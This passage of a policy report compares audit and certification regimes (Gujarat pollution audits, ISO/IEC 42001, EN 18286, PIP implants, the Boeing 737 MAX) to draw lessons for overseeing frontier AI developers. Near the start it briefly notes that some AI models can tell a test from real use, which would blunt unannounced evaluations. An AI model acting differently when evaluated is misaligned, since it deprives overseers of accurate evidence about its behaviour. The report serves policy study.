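
The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because it came a year later. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors even more honest. But this comparison is over time and not randomised, so something else that changed that season could explain the rise.

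So the Gujarat results are not evidence that a law would work if it only moved the choice of auditor from the company to a public body. The whole package looks affordable. The researchers tentatively put its cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of the cleaner air and water at about $7,300. However, they observed it for only two years, and they note that auditors and recheckers might eventually collude.

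### From factories to AI developers

ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since December 2023, so there has been little time for studies like these. The Danish researchers used nine years of records, and the American study of OHSAS 18001 used more than twenty. A comparison group would also be hard to find, because several of the largest AI developers already have the certificate and few similar companies lack it.

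The effect of certification is even harder to measure when the harms are rare. A researcher needs roughly 300 accidents in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 20% reduction from luck. Warehouses have that many within a few years, but AI-assisted epidemics are too rare to study this way. Researchers could instead count smaller events at AI companies, such as bypassed safeguards, stolen passwords or incidents that staff reported late. But in Ontario, serious injuries fell faster at certified firms while minor ones did not, so a drop in small incidents at an AI company might be weak evidence that large ones have become less likely.

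The problem that applies most directly to AI is that companies hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001 among the schemes that work this way, and in 2013 they knew of no audit market that worked differently. AI developers' certificates come from the same arrangement. Their auditors are not necessarily as unreliable as those in Gujarat, where an audit often cost less than the measurements it required. Duflo and colleagues think auditors are likely to be more honest in a market with a few large firms that have reputations to protect, but they add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

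Accreditation assessors also observe some of the certification bodies' audits. In Gujarat, engineering colleges took the measurements again after the audit. Observation is a weaker check because auditors know when they are being watched and can be more careful that day.

Repeating an AI audit in that way would be difficult under ISO/IEC 42001. Gujarat had a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so two honest teams testing the same chimney should have got similar numbers. A second auditor at an AI company could check that the risk assessment exists and that someone ran the tests it calls for, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Rerunning a test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would be closer to what the colleges did, provided someone outside the company had set the threshold for failing.

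Even an accurate audit of an AI developer may change little if no customer or regulator acts on it. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty.

Another problem would remain even if auditors were better paid. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day. Unannounced visits were a fairly good remedy, but they may work less well for AI, because some models can now distinguish a test from real use and may do so even when the developer does not know the evaluator is coming.

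## EN 18286: a quality-management standard written for the EU AI Act

Most of the certified companies in those studies had adopted their management systems voluntarily. Article 17 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system. Such a system consists of the policies, procedures and records a company uses to make sure its products meet stated requirements. A provider is, roughly, the company that puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name.

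An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because the Act lists its use as sensitive. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, mentions critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement among the sensitive uses. For all high-risk systems, Article 17 requires a written compliance strategy, controls on design and testing, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and clear responsibilities. The law firm CMS, in its guide *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, expects the authorities to turn first to the quality management system's records when they have questions about a product.

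### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The European Commission prefers to rely on international standards where it can. But it compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the AI Act and ruled the standard unsuitable, because the two differ on what "risk" means and on what the management system is for.

ISO's management-system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include losing a big customer. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of the new European standard, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury to people's health, interference with their fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment, so losing a customer does not count.

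The draft also defines quality differently from ISO 9001. Under ISO 9001, quality includes meeting customers' expectations, so a bakery that delivers good bread late has a quality problem. In the draft, quality means meeting regulatory requirements, above all those of the AI Act. A program that cuts 1,000 job applications to 20 may satisfy an employer, but it has poor quality under the draft's definition if it discriminates unlawfully.

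### What the standard requires

CEN and CENELEC opened the draft to public comment in October 2025 and published the final standard, EN 18286:2026, the following year. The published edition has the same title and purpose as the draft, but its wording may differ because the committee could revise the text after the consultation.

A provider starts by listing the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems and writing a strategy for meeting them. The Act sets seven essential requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, good data and accuracy. For each one, the provider can show that it complies by following a European standard written for the purpose or technical rules that the Commission has adopted. It can also use another standard or its own method, but must then justify the choice and supply objective evidence that the method works.

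The next requirements follow the life cycle of each product. The provider must state the system's intended purpose and turn the law's requirements into features that engineers can build and test. Test plans must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use and include numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for passing. The provider must complete validation before the system goes on sale, and again for later modifications.

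EN 18286 has a separate procedure for changes, because an AI system may behave differently after an update or as it learns from new data. The provider must decide whether a change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass.

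The provider monitors the system until nobody uses it any more, collecting logs, complaints and reports from the organisations that use it, which the Act calls deployers. If the provider finds that its system caused a serious incident, or that a link is reasonably plausible, it must tell the authorities. The draft allows at most two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The first report may be incomplete.

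Two tables at the back of the draft match its clauses with those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Leadership, planning, support and performance evaluation have counterparts in both standards. The tables list none for the compliance strategy or for the clause on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents. The tables are rough, however, because the clause on operation and control includes a passage on documenting failures that, according to a note in the draft, is identical to one in ISO/IEC 42001.

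### A certified company that sells hiring software

If the company that ranks job applicants already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it can keep much of what it built, including its division of responsibilities, training records, document control, process for recording where data came from, and method for correcting failures. The table shows where that is not enough.

| Subject | What the company has | What it must add |
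|---|---|---|
| Law | A policy that promises to meet applicable requirements | A list of the legal requirements for the ranking software and a written strategy for meeting them |
| Risk | Its own criteria for acceptable risk | A risk management system that protects health, safety and fundamental rights as the Act requires |
| Testing | A bias test with a limit of three percentage points | Evidence that the test and its limit satisfy the law |
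| Documents | Records of how the company manages AI | A technical file on the ranking software for the authorities, and instructions for employers |
| Changes | New risk assessments after major changes | A procedure for spotting substantial modifications |
| After sale | The monitoring it chose for itself | Monitoring for as long as any employer uses the software, and incident reports on a deadline |

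Suppose an employer then notices that the software has been ranking applicants over 50 low. A breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so if the rankings broke age discrimination law, the company must report it within 15 days. It must also find the cause, check whether its other products have the same fault, and inform the affected employers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it would have had to correct the failure but not report it to an authority.

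Like ISO/IEC 42001, the draft lets the company decide how large a gap between men's and women's chances of an interview is acceptable. But the company now has to derive that number from the law, and an authority can reject it. A company that tolerated a gap of ten points might have trouble explaining it to a regulator.

The draft European standard requires less than ISO/IEC 42001 in a few places. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, whereas the draft only lists audit results among the information that a management review should consider. The draft also makes it optional to have a channel for staff to report concerns. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would do well to keep both the audits and the channel.

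The law also does not always require an outside assessor. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it has to pass a conformity assessment. In some cases the provider carries this out itself, and in others a notified body (an outside organisation designated by a government) does. For hiring software, the Act prescribes self-assessment. So an outside auditor checks the company for its voluntary certificate, but no outsider has to check before sale that it has met its legal duty. The authorities can demand its documents later and order it to fix or withdraw the product.

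The company still has some time because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, moved the start of the duties for listed uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Few software companies are likely to benefit from this exemption for long, because they update their products so often.

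### How the presumption of conformity works

EN 18286 is a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Its use is voluntary, but anyone who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. This presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission has assessed the finished standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

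EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that its citation took effect on 14 October.

If the hiring company follows the standard, its quality management system is presumed to satisfy Article 17. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. An authority would have to prove that the system does not comply, whereas without the standard the company would have to persuade the authority that it does. Authorities can still ask questions, inspect the records and show that the company did not follow the standard. The presumption is weaker than a licence, because no official has approved anything, but stronger than an ISO certificate, which gives its holder no such presumption under the Act.

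An annex to the draft lists what the presumption covers, including all the elements listed in Article 17, the basic duty in Article 11 to prepare technical documentation, and monitoring after sale under Article 72. The European Commission's 2025 request for the standards had described the Act's presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which would leave out Article 17. But Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin written after the citation, states that providers who implement EN 18286 will benefit from a presumption for Article 17.

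Articles 9 to 15 contain most of the substantive requirements for the product, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission has requested separate standards for these. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, reports that all of those standards were unfinished as of October 2026. Even the part of Article 17 on risk management counts as covered only if the provider's risk system complies with Article 9. For now, the hiring company can obtain a presumption that it is properly organised, but not that its rankings are accurate or its training data good enough.

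The presumption can also end if the European Parliament or a member state objects that a standard falls short of the law and the Commission restricts or withdraws the citation.

### Objections to the way Europe writes its standards

The most obvious complaint is delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first citation came almost three and a half years after the request. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, although companies could in principle have complied without them, because the Act's requirements apply whether or not a standard exists.

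Three and a half years is quick for a European standard. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice* reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform that it expects to cut the average development time from six years to four. The reform would also let companies use interim results to support their compliance while the full standard is still in preparation. The AI Act already allows the Commission to respond to delays by writing its own "common specifications". The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

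A deeper objection is that private organisations are deciding matters of fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards were being made. It relied on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. If the standards are law, the group argued, the people who write them should face the same demands for openness and accountability as other lawmakers.

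The European Commission replied that it controls both ends of the process, since it writes the request for a standard and decides whether to cite the result. Its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. But the Commission also said it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard fits the law. This division works well for the strength of a steel beam but less well for bias in hiring, where the choice of statistical test partly determines who counts as a victim of discrimination. The Commission could refuse to cite a bad standard, though that would prolong an already long delay.

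The draft of EN 18286 shows how a standards committee can weaken a right. A company that develops AI to recruit or manage staff could conform to the standard without consulting workers and their representatives. The draft calls this consultation "essential", but only in an example of what a provider "should consider", and in a standard "should" marks a recommendation.

Corporate Europe Observatory also argued that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission disputes this, citing a survey within the committee in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It adds that industry's strong presence is reasonable because industry has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The consumer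 organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed from the beginning.

The survey is weak evidence either way because a headcount does not measure influence. An expert whose employer pays for full-time standards work can achieve more than a volunteer who joins one call a month. Outsiders also can't check the figures, because the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. The Commission told the campaigners that it had no documents showing who the experts worked for.

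The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, it announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request gave the campaigners some support on secrecy.

Access to the finished text is a related problem. Standards bodies get part of their funding from selling documents, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 for sale. In 2024 the Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest exists in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this but argues that a standard becomes part of the law only when it is cited, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. By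 that reasoning, it has had to disclose EN 18286 on request since October 2026. The reform it proposed that month would create registers where anyone could read such standards for free. That would help a rejected job applicant find out what the software company should have done, but it would come too late for anyone who wanted to influence the text.

### No standard for general-purpose models

EN 18286 applies to AI systems with a stated purpose, such as ranking applicants. Frontier developers' main products are general-purpose models, which can rank applicants, write software or explain virology, and the AI Act covers these models in a separate chapter. A frontier developer would need an Article 17 quality management system if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, but not merely because it had trained a very capable model.

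The standard may still affect such developers indirectly. If the hiring company builds its software on a rented language model, it has to set criteria for choosing the supplier, monitor the supplier's performance and keep the model under its own quality management system. A small software firm is unlikely to get much information from a frontier developer this way, and it will ask about hiring rather than biological weapons or loss of control.

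The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, with the same presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026. The Commission instead refers developers to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which it regards as a comparable practical tool, although following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

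Neither the Parliament's briefing nor the Commission's FAQ explains why the Commission has held back. One plausible reason is that the same committee system was already far behind on the high-risk standards. The subject is also harder to standardise. EN 18286 ties its tests and limits to a product's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. For a model with thousands of uses, a committee would first have to agree on which dangers to test for and how much risk is too much.

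## Medical devices and aircraft: management systems as a condition of approval

A company that sells high-risk AI in Europe must run a quality management system, and for many uses it may then assess its own product. Manufacturers of aircraft and the riskier medical devices must also run such a system, but someone outside the company has to approve the product as well. Both industries have combined the two checks for decades, and investigators have documented in detail how the combination failed.

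### ISO 13485 in American law

ISO 13485 is the quality management standard for medical devices. It resembles ISO 9001, but its committee wrote it with regulators in mind, so it gives less weight to customer satisfaction and more to keeping records, tracing parts and handling complaints. On 2 February 2026 it became binding on manufacturers under American law through the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Quality Management System Regulation, which incorporates the 2016 edition by reference. In its question-and-answer page, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), the FDA describes the standard as substantially similar to the agency's earlier rules. The FDA added some requirements to keep the ISO text from conflicting with other American law.

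The regulation refers only to the 2016 edition. If ISO revises the standard, the requirements for American manufacturers stay the same until the FDA evaluates the new text and amends its regulation. So a private committee can't change the law by publishing a new edition, though the FDA may end up enforcing an old one for years. Anyone can read the standard online for free.

A company that makes a pump for feeding painkillers into a patient's vein must get FDA clearance before selling it, usually by showing that the pump is equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices, such as silicone breast implants, need approval based on clinical studies. Many simple devices, such as tongue depressors, need neither clearance nor approval. The quality regulation separately covers how the company designs and makes the pump. An FDA inspector might ask what the company did after a nurse reported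 that a pump had run too fast, who investigated, and whether the same fault could occur in other pumps.

An ISO 13485 certificate does not replace this inspection. The FDA neither requires nor issues certificates, and it can inspect a certified manufacturer like any other. It schedules inspections by risk, whereas certification bodies audit yearly. The voluntary Medical Device Single Audit Program comes closer to a substitute, because one audit serves the regulators of several countries and the FDA can accept the report in place of a routine inspection. But those regulators authorise the auditors, and the audit covers their legal requirements as well as the ISO standard.

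In 2026, FDA inspectors also gained access to a company's internal audits, audits of suppliers and management reviews, which the old rules had kept from them. The FDA argues that manufacturers already show these documents to other regulators. The old exemption had a benefit, though, because an engineer who expects a government inspector to read her internal audit may write a milder one. A regulator with the same access to an AI developer's internal audits would learn more from honest companies, but might make some of them less candid in those audits.

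### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, no government agency approves medical devices before sale. Instead, manufacturers of riskier devices hire a notified body, as some providers of high-risk AI must. Breast implants have been in the highest risk class since 2003, so the notified body had to examine both the manufacturer's quality system and the product's design file.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant maker in the south of France, hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was a former salesman with no scientific training. The company was once the world's third-largest supplier of breast implants, and an estimated 300,000 women in 65 countries received its implants, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Sorcerer's apprentice of breast implants', Jean-Claude Mas, jailed four years*.

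PIP's design file specified NuSil, a silicone gel made for medical use, but the company filled most of its implants with its own mixture of industrial silicone oils. In *The great French breast implant scandal*, Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet (2012) found from police transcripts that NuSil cost about 35 euros a litre and PIP's gel about 5. PIP saved roughly 10 euros per implant, which sold for about 300 euros in France and 100 abroad. Investigators estimated that the substitution saved the company nearly 1.2 million euros in 2009.

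The *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), from the French health products agency Afssaps, lists 13 audits of PIP's quality system by TÜV Rheinland between October 1996 and January 2010. The first was preparatory, and all the others ended in PIP's favour. According to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), from 1998 to 2008 TÜV announced every visit in advance, never inspected PIP's business records and never ordered an inspection of the implants.

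PIP had ten days' notice of each visit. Mas and former managers told police that workers used the time to remove the industrial silicone and prepare documents that did not mention it. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, PIP also kept large purchases of industrial gel out of its books and falsified invoices to show that it had bought enough medical gel. An auditor who compared the documents would have found them consistent.

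The people who ran PIP's quality system knew that not every implant contained NuSil. In 2005 the heads of production, quality control and research asked Mas to use it in all of them, and he told them that was economically impossible. In 2009 the quality director refused to keep signing off implants for shipment, so the chief executive signed instead. TÜV last audited the system in January 2010 and found it compliant, a result that the purchasing manager told police left her "close to tears".

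The state agency, Afssaps, did little better. It inspected the factory in June 2001 and found one batch in which PIP had mixed the two components of NuSil in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP blamed a weighing error and promised tighter controls, and Afssaps did not inspect the factory again for almost nine years. During that time the agency had between five and nine medical device inspectors to cover several thousand companies, and TÜV did not send it the audit reports.

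Afssaps finally acted because of a rise in reported ruptures, a surgeon's warnings and an anonymous tip with photographs. It gave PIP five days' notice of an inspection in March 2010, and the inspectors saw nothing odd on the first day. The next morning they went to the production site without telling PIP and found six empty containers of industrial silicone along an outside wall. Within two weeks Afssaps had taken the implants off the market. A court in Marseille later sentenced Mas to four years in prison for aggravated fraud.

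Afssaps doubts that even an unannounced inspection would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. The agency had an interest in that conclusion, since it had made no such inspection itself, and its own inspectors made their discovery by going where PIP did not expect them. Testing the product would have been even more reliable, since French laboratories later used chemical analysis to distinguish PIP's gels from NuSil.

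PIP sold saline implants in the United States but never obtained approval there for its silicone ones. This kept the silicone gel off the American market, but it doesn't prove that the FDA would have caught the fraud, because a company can submit genuine samples for approval and change the filling afterwards.

### What a certifier owes the patient

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do under the European directive on medical devices.

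In 2017 the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, the notified body had to take every step necessary to find out whether the certificate could stand. The court also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients, and left compensation to national law.

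Schmitt lost her case in Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which found that TÜV had no reason to know of the fraud before her operation. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen see a difficulty in this reasoning, because a certifier must act on evidence of a problem but is unlikely to find any if it only makes announced visits. They add that certification was never meant to detect fraud and depends on companies' willingness to follow the rules.

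French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, partly because the company had not reacted to the FDA's 2000 findings about PIP. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Toulon court held TÜV liable again in 2017, in a case brought by more than 20,000 women. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal also ruled against TÜV.

Legislators took up most of what TÜV had not done. The European Commission began with a recommendation in 2013, published on EUR-Lex, which set benchmarks for unannounced audits. Then came a binding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). As adopted, it requires a notified body to do the following:

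- Audit the manufacturer at least once a year, and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, on a plan that it keeps secret from the manufacturer.
- Test a sample of devices during the unannounced visit, or take samples from the market.
- For the highest risk class, test the materials that are essential to the device and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of devices made.
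- Replace the lead auditor after three years in a row, as a general rule.
- Suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if a sample differs from the approved design.

The check on quantities is aimed at cases like PIP, which bought far too little NuSil for the number of implants it sold. Forged invoices would still defeat the check unless the auditor also asked the supplier. One unannounced visit every five years is infrequent, and the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, the arrangement that led to so many false readings in Gujarat.

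In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission reports that these rules have made devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost. At first there were so few notified bodies that manufacturers had to queue. To avoid shortages, the EU extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. The Commission now wants to simplify the law.

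### Three approvals for an aircraft

An airliner needs three approvals from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate approves the design of the aircraft and its parts. A production certificate allows a manufacturer with a quality system to build copies of that design. Finally, each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it may carry passengers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers the type and production certificates as a possible model for approving AI.

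To obtain a type certificate, the manufacturer draws up certification plans that list the applicable safety rules and the test, calculation or inspection that will show compliance with each. The FAA checks some of the results itself and delegates the rest, often to the manufacturer's own employees. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could approve documents on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 40 people oversaw them.

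The FAA has practical reasons to delegate this work to Boeing employees. Few people outside Boeing understand its flight controls as well as the engineers who design them, and the FAA could not easily hire hundreds of such specialists. Delegation in some form goes back many decades, and flying became extremely safe over that period. But an employee who should tell the FAA about a problem has a manager who may not want the delay. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated powers said they had perceived undue pressure.

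### Where the checks on the 737 MAX failed

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing therefore applied to amend the old type certificate, and the FAA concentrated on what had changed. Boeing also wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, because airlines would have to pay for that training.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. It could now move the tail by 2.5 degrees, and a single faulty sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the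 air could trigger it.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Under that assumption, the failure did not count as catastrophic in normal flight, and the design did not need a second sensor as a safeguard. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced only the movement of the tail. They had not simulated the sensor failure, which would set off several other warnings at the same time in a real cockpit.

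Contrary evidence existed as early as 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The US House transportation committee later found that four of the employees with delegated powers knew of this result and did not report it to the FAA.

According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew that the 2016 change had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. By then the FAA had handed most of the certification plans to Boeing. At Boeing's request, the training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, although a jury acquitted the only one charged.

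The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a failure. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing another 157 people. The FAA then grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months. When the aircraft returned to service, its software compared two sensors, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

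So the main failure came at the first approval, the design approval, because even a perfect factory would have produced the same dangerous software.

### The door plug and the 2024 rule

The next failure was in the factory. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it. Boeing's procedure required a record whenever workers removed a part, but they made none, so no inspector knew to check the plug.

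The FAA had powers no certification body has. It grounded 171 aircraft the next day and released each one only after an inspection. It capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. It sent more inspectors into the factories and gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality. Since 2019 it had also been issuing the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft itself instead of leaving that to Boeing. It did not withdraw the production certificate, which would have stopped the factory and left airlines short of aircraft for years. The cap hurt Boeing with less harm to others. An AI regulator might want a similar power, since customers could come to depend on a model as airlines depend on Boeing's aircraft.

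In April 2024 the FAA published a rule that requires aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system. Congress had ordered it in 2020, after the MAX crashes, and airlines had been under a similar duty for years. The rule applies to companies that hold both the type certificate and the production certificate for a product, and gives existing ones until 2027. It has four parts:

- A safety policy, for which a named senior executive is accountable.
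- Risk management, in which the company looks for hazards, judges how likely and how severe they are, and reduces those it finds unacceptable.
- Assurance, which means checking that the measures work, partly through confidential reports from employees.
- Promotion, which covers training and telling staff about hazards.

This is close to the plan-do-check-act cycle of ISO 9001, but it aims to prevent accidents rather than satisfy customers. The main difference is that the FAA oversees the system itself and can enforce the rule.

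The rule's benefit is uncertain because Boeing already had a voluntary safety management system, which the NTSB judged inadequate, when the door plug blew out. Boeing's procedure for removing parts had also been a problem for about ten years, despite attempts to correct it. Under the new rule, the FAA can at least demand to know why a correction failed, but it had failed to act on this recurring problem under the rules it already had. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork and too little on inspections.

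### Which check suited which failure

Management systems exist to prevent failures like the missing bolts. As far as anyone knows, the workers did not mean to hide anything. With a working record system, an inspector would have been sent to the panel, and Boeing's managers would have had to deal with a procedure that staff had been ignoring for years.

MCAS is a harder case. Good control of design changes should have ensured that the flight-test staff told the people who set the training about the change, but it would not have shown that the software was dangerous. An auditor checking Boeing against a standard like ISO 9001 would have found a hazard assessment, simulator tests and signatures. To learn that the assumption about how pilots would react was wrong, someone had to test ordinary pilots in a simulator with a broken sensor and all the alarms sounding.

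A management system was almost useless against PIP because the head of the company was the one cheating. The company's quality staff had found the problem years earlier and reported it to him. Only checks that did not rely on PIP's word could have worked, such as testing implants bought from a hospital or asking NuSil how much gel it had sold. Giving the quality director a safe way to call the regulator would have cost less than either.

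All three failures also involved dependence on the regulated firm. TÜV Rheinland depended on PIP for its fee and its information. The FAA did not have the same conflict of interest, because it did not need Boeing's money and Boeing could not replace it with a gentler regulator. But it still relied on Boeing's engineers to check the design and on Boeing's records to check the factory. Taking the choice of auditor away from AI developers would therefore solve only part of the problem. A public body that replaced the auditor but had to borrow the developer's staff, tests and computers could end up as dependent on the developer as the FAA was on Boeing in 2016.

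In 2020, Congress tried to reduce the FAA's dependence on manufacturers. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to exercise delegated powers, and it may not delegate the certification of certain critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them.

### What these industries have and frontier AI lacks

Regulators of aircraft and devices failed in these cases despite advantages that a regulator of frontier AI would lack or have only in part. One is agreement on what to test and what counts as passing. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. It found that government agencies in the older industries commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show by tests set in advance that they stay within that limit. American nuclear operators, for example, must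 keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. The FAA's usual limit for airliners is about one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. AI companies, by contrast, mostly worked with loosely defined dangers and responses.

A numerical limit works only if failures are classified correctly. The limit of one in a billion did not stop MCAS because Boeing had put the failure in a milder category, to which the limit did not apply. The frontier developers' risk tiers could fail in the same way. If a developer wrongly puts a third-tier model in the second tier, the strict rule for the third tier will not apply to it.

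Aviation regulators also have better accident data than device regulators. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, independent investigators examine crashes and publish their findings, and the FAA could estimate the danger of the MAX within weeks of its first crash. Afssaps, by contrast, received too few reports before 2009 to see that PIP's implants ruptured more often than others, and it needed PIP's sales figures to calculate a rupture rate. Even so, ruptures were frequent enough to eventually expose the company. A regulator could not rely on such a warning for the worst dangers of AI, because a single AI-assisted epidemic would already be a catastrophe.

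The third advantage is that the product stays the same. An approved aircraft design may remain in production for decades, and the manufacturer needs approval to change it. European device makers need the notified body's consent before making a change that could affect safety. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, and a model that was safe as a chatbot may be dangerous once a customer lets it run programs on its own. A review that took about five years, as the MAX's did, would outlast several generations of models.

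AI is easier to control in one respect, because every copy of a trained model is identical. There is no equivalent of a forgotten bolt, and a regulator could use a digital fingerprint to verify that a company is running the tested version. A company could still repeat PIP's trick by weakening the safeguards around the model after the test. To catch that, a regulator would have to test the service customers use, without warning.

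## Laws that make frontier developers publish and follow safety frameworks

No regulator has set a limit for AI models like the one on catastrophic failures in airliners, so frontier developers have set their own in frontier safety frameworks. These began as voluntary promises. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, and the European Union has a code of practice centred on a similar document. None of these rules requires a developer to get an ISO certificate or permission to release a model, but a developer can face a penalty under the state laws for breaking its own framework.

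### What a framework contains

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The five frameworks had similar outlines. Each named a few severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set thresholds for them. Each also described how the company tests its models, what safeguards it adds when a model reaches a threshold, and who makes the decision.

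OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, labels the second tier of biological and chemical risk "High". A model reaches this tier if it can help novices create a known threat, and it must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it.

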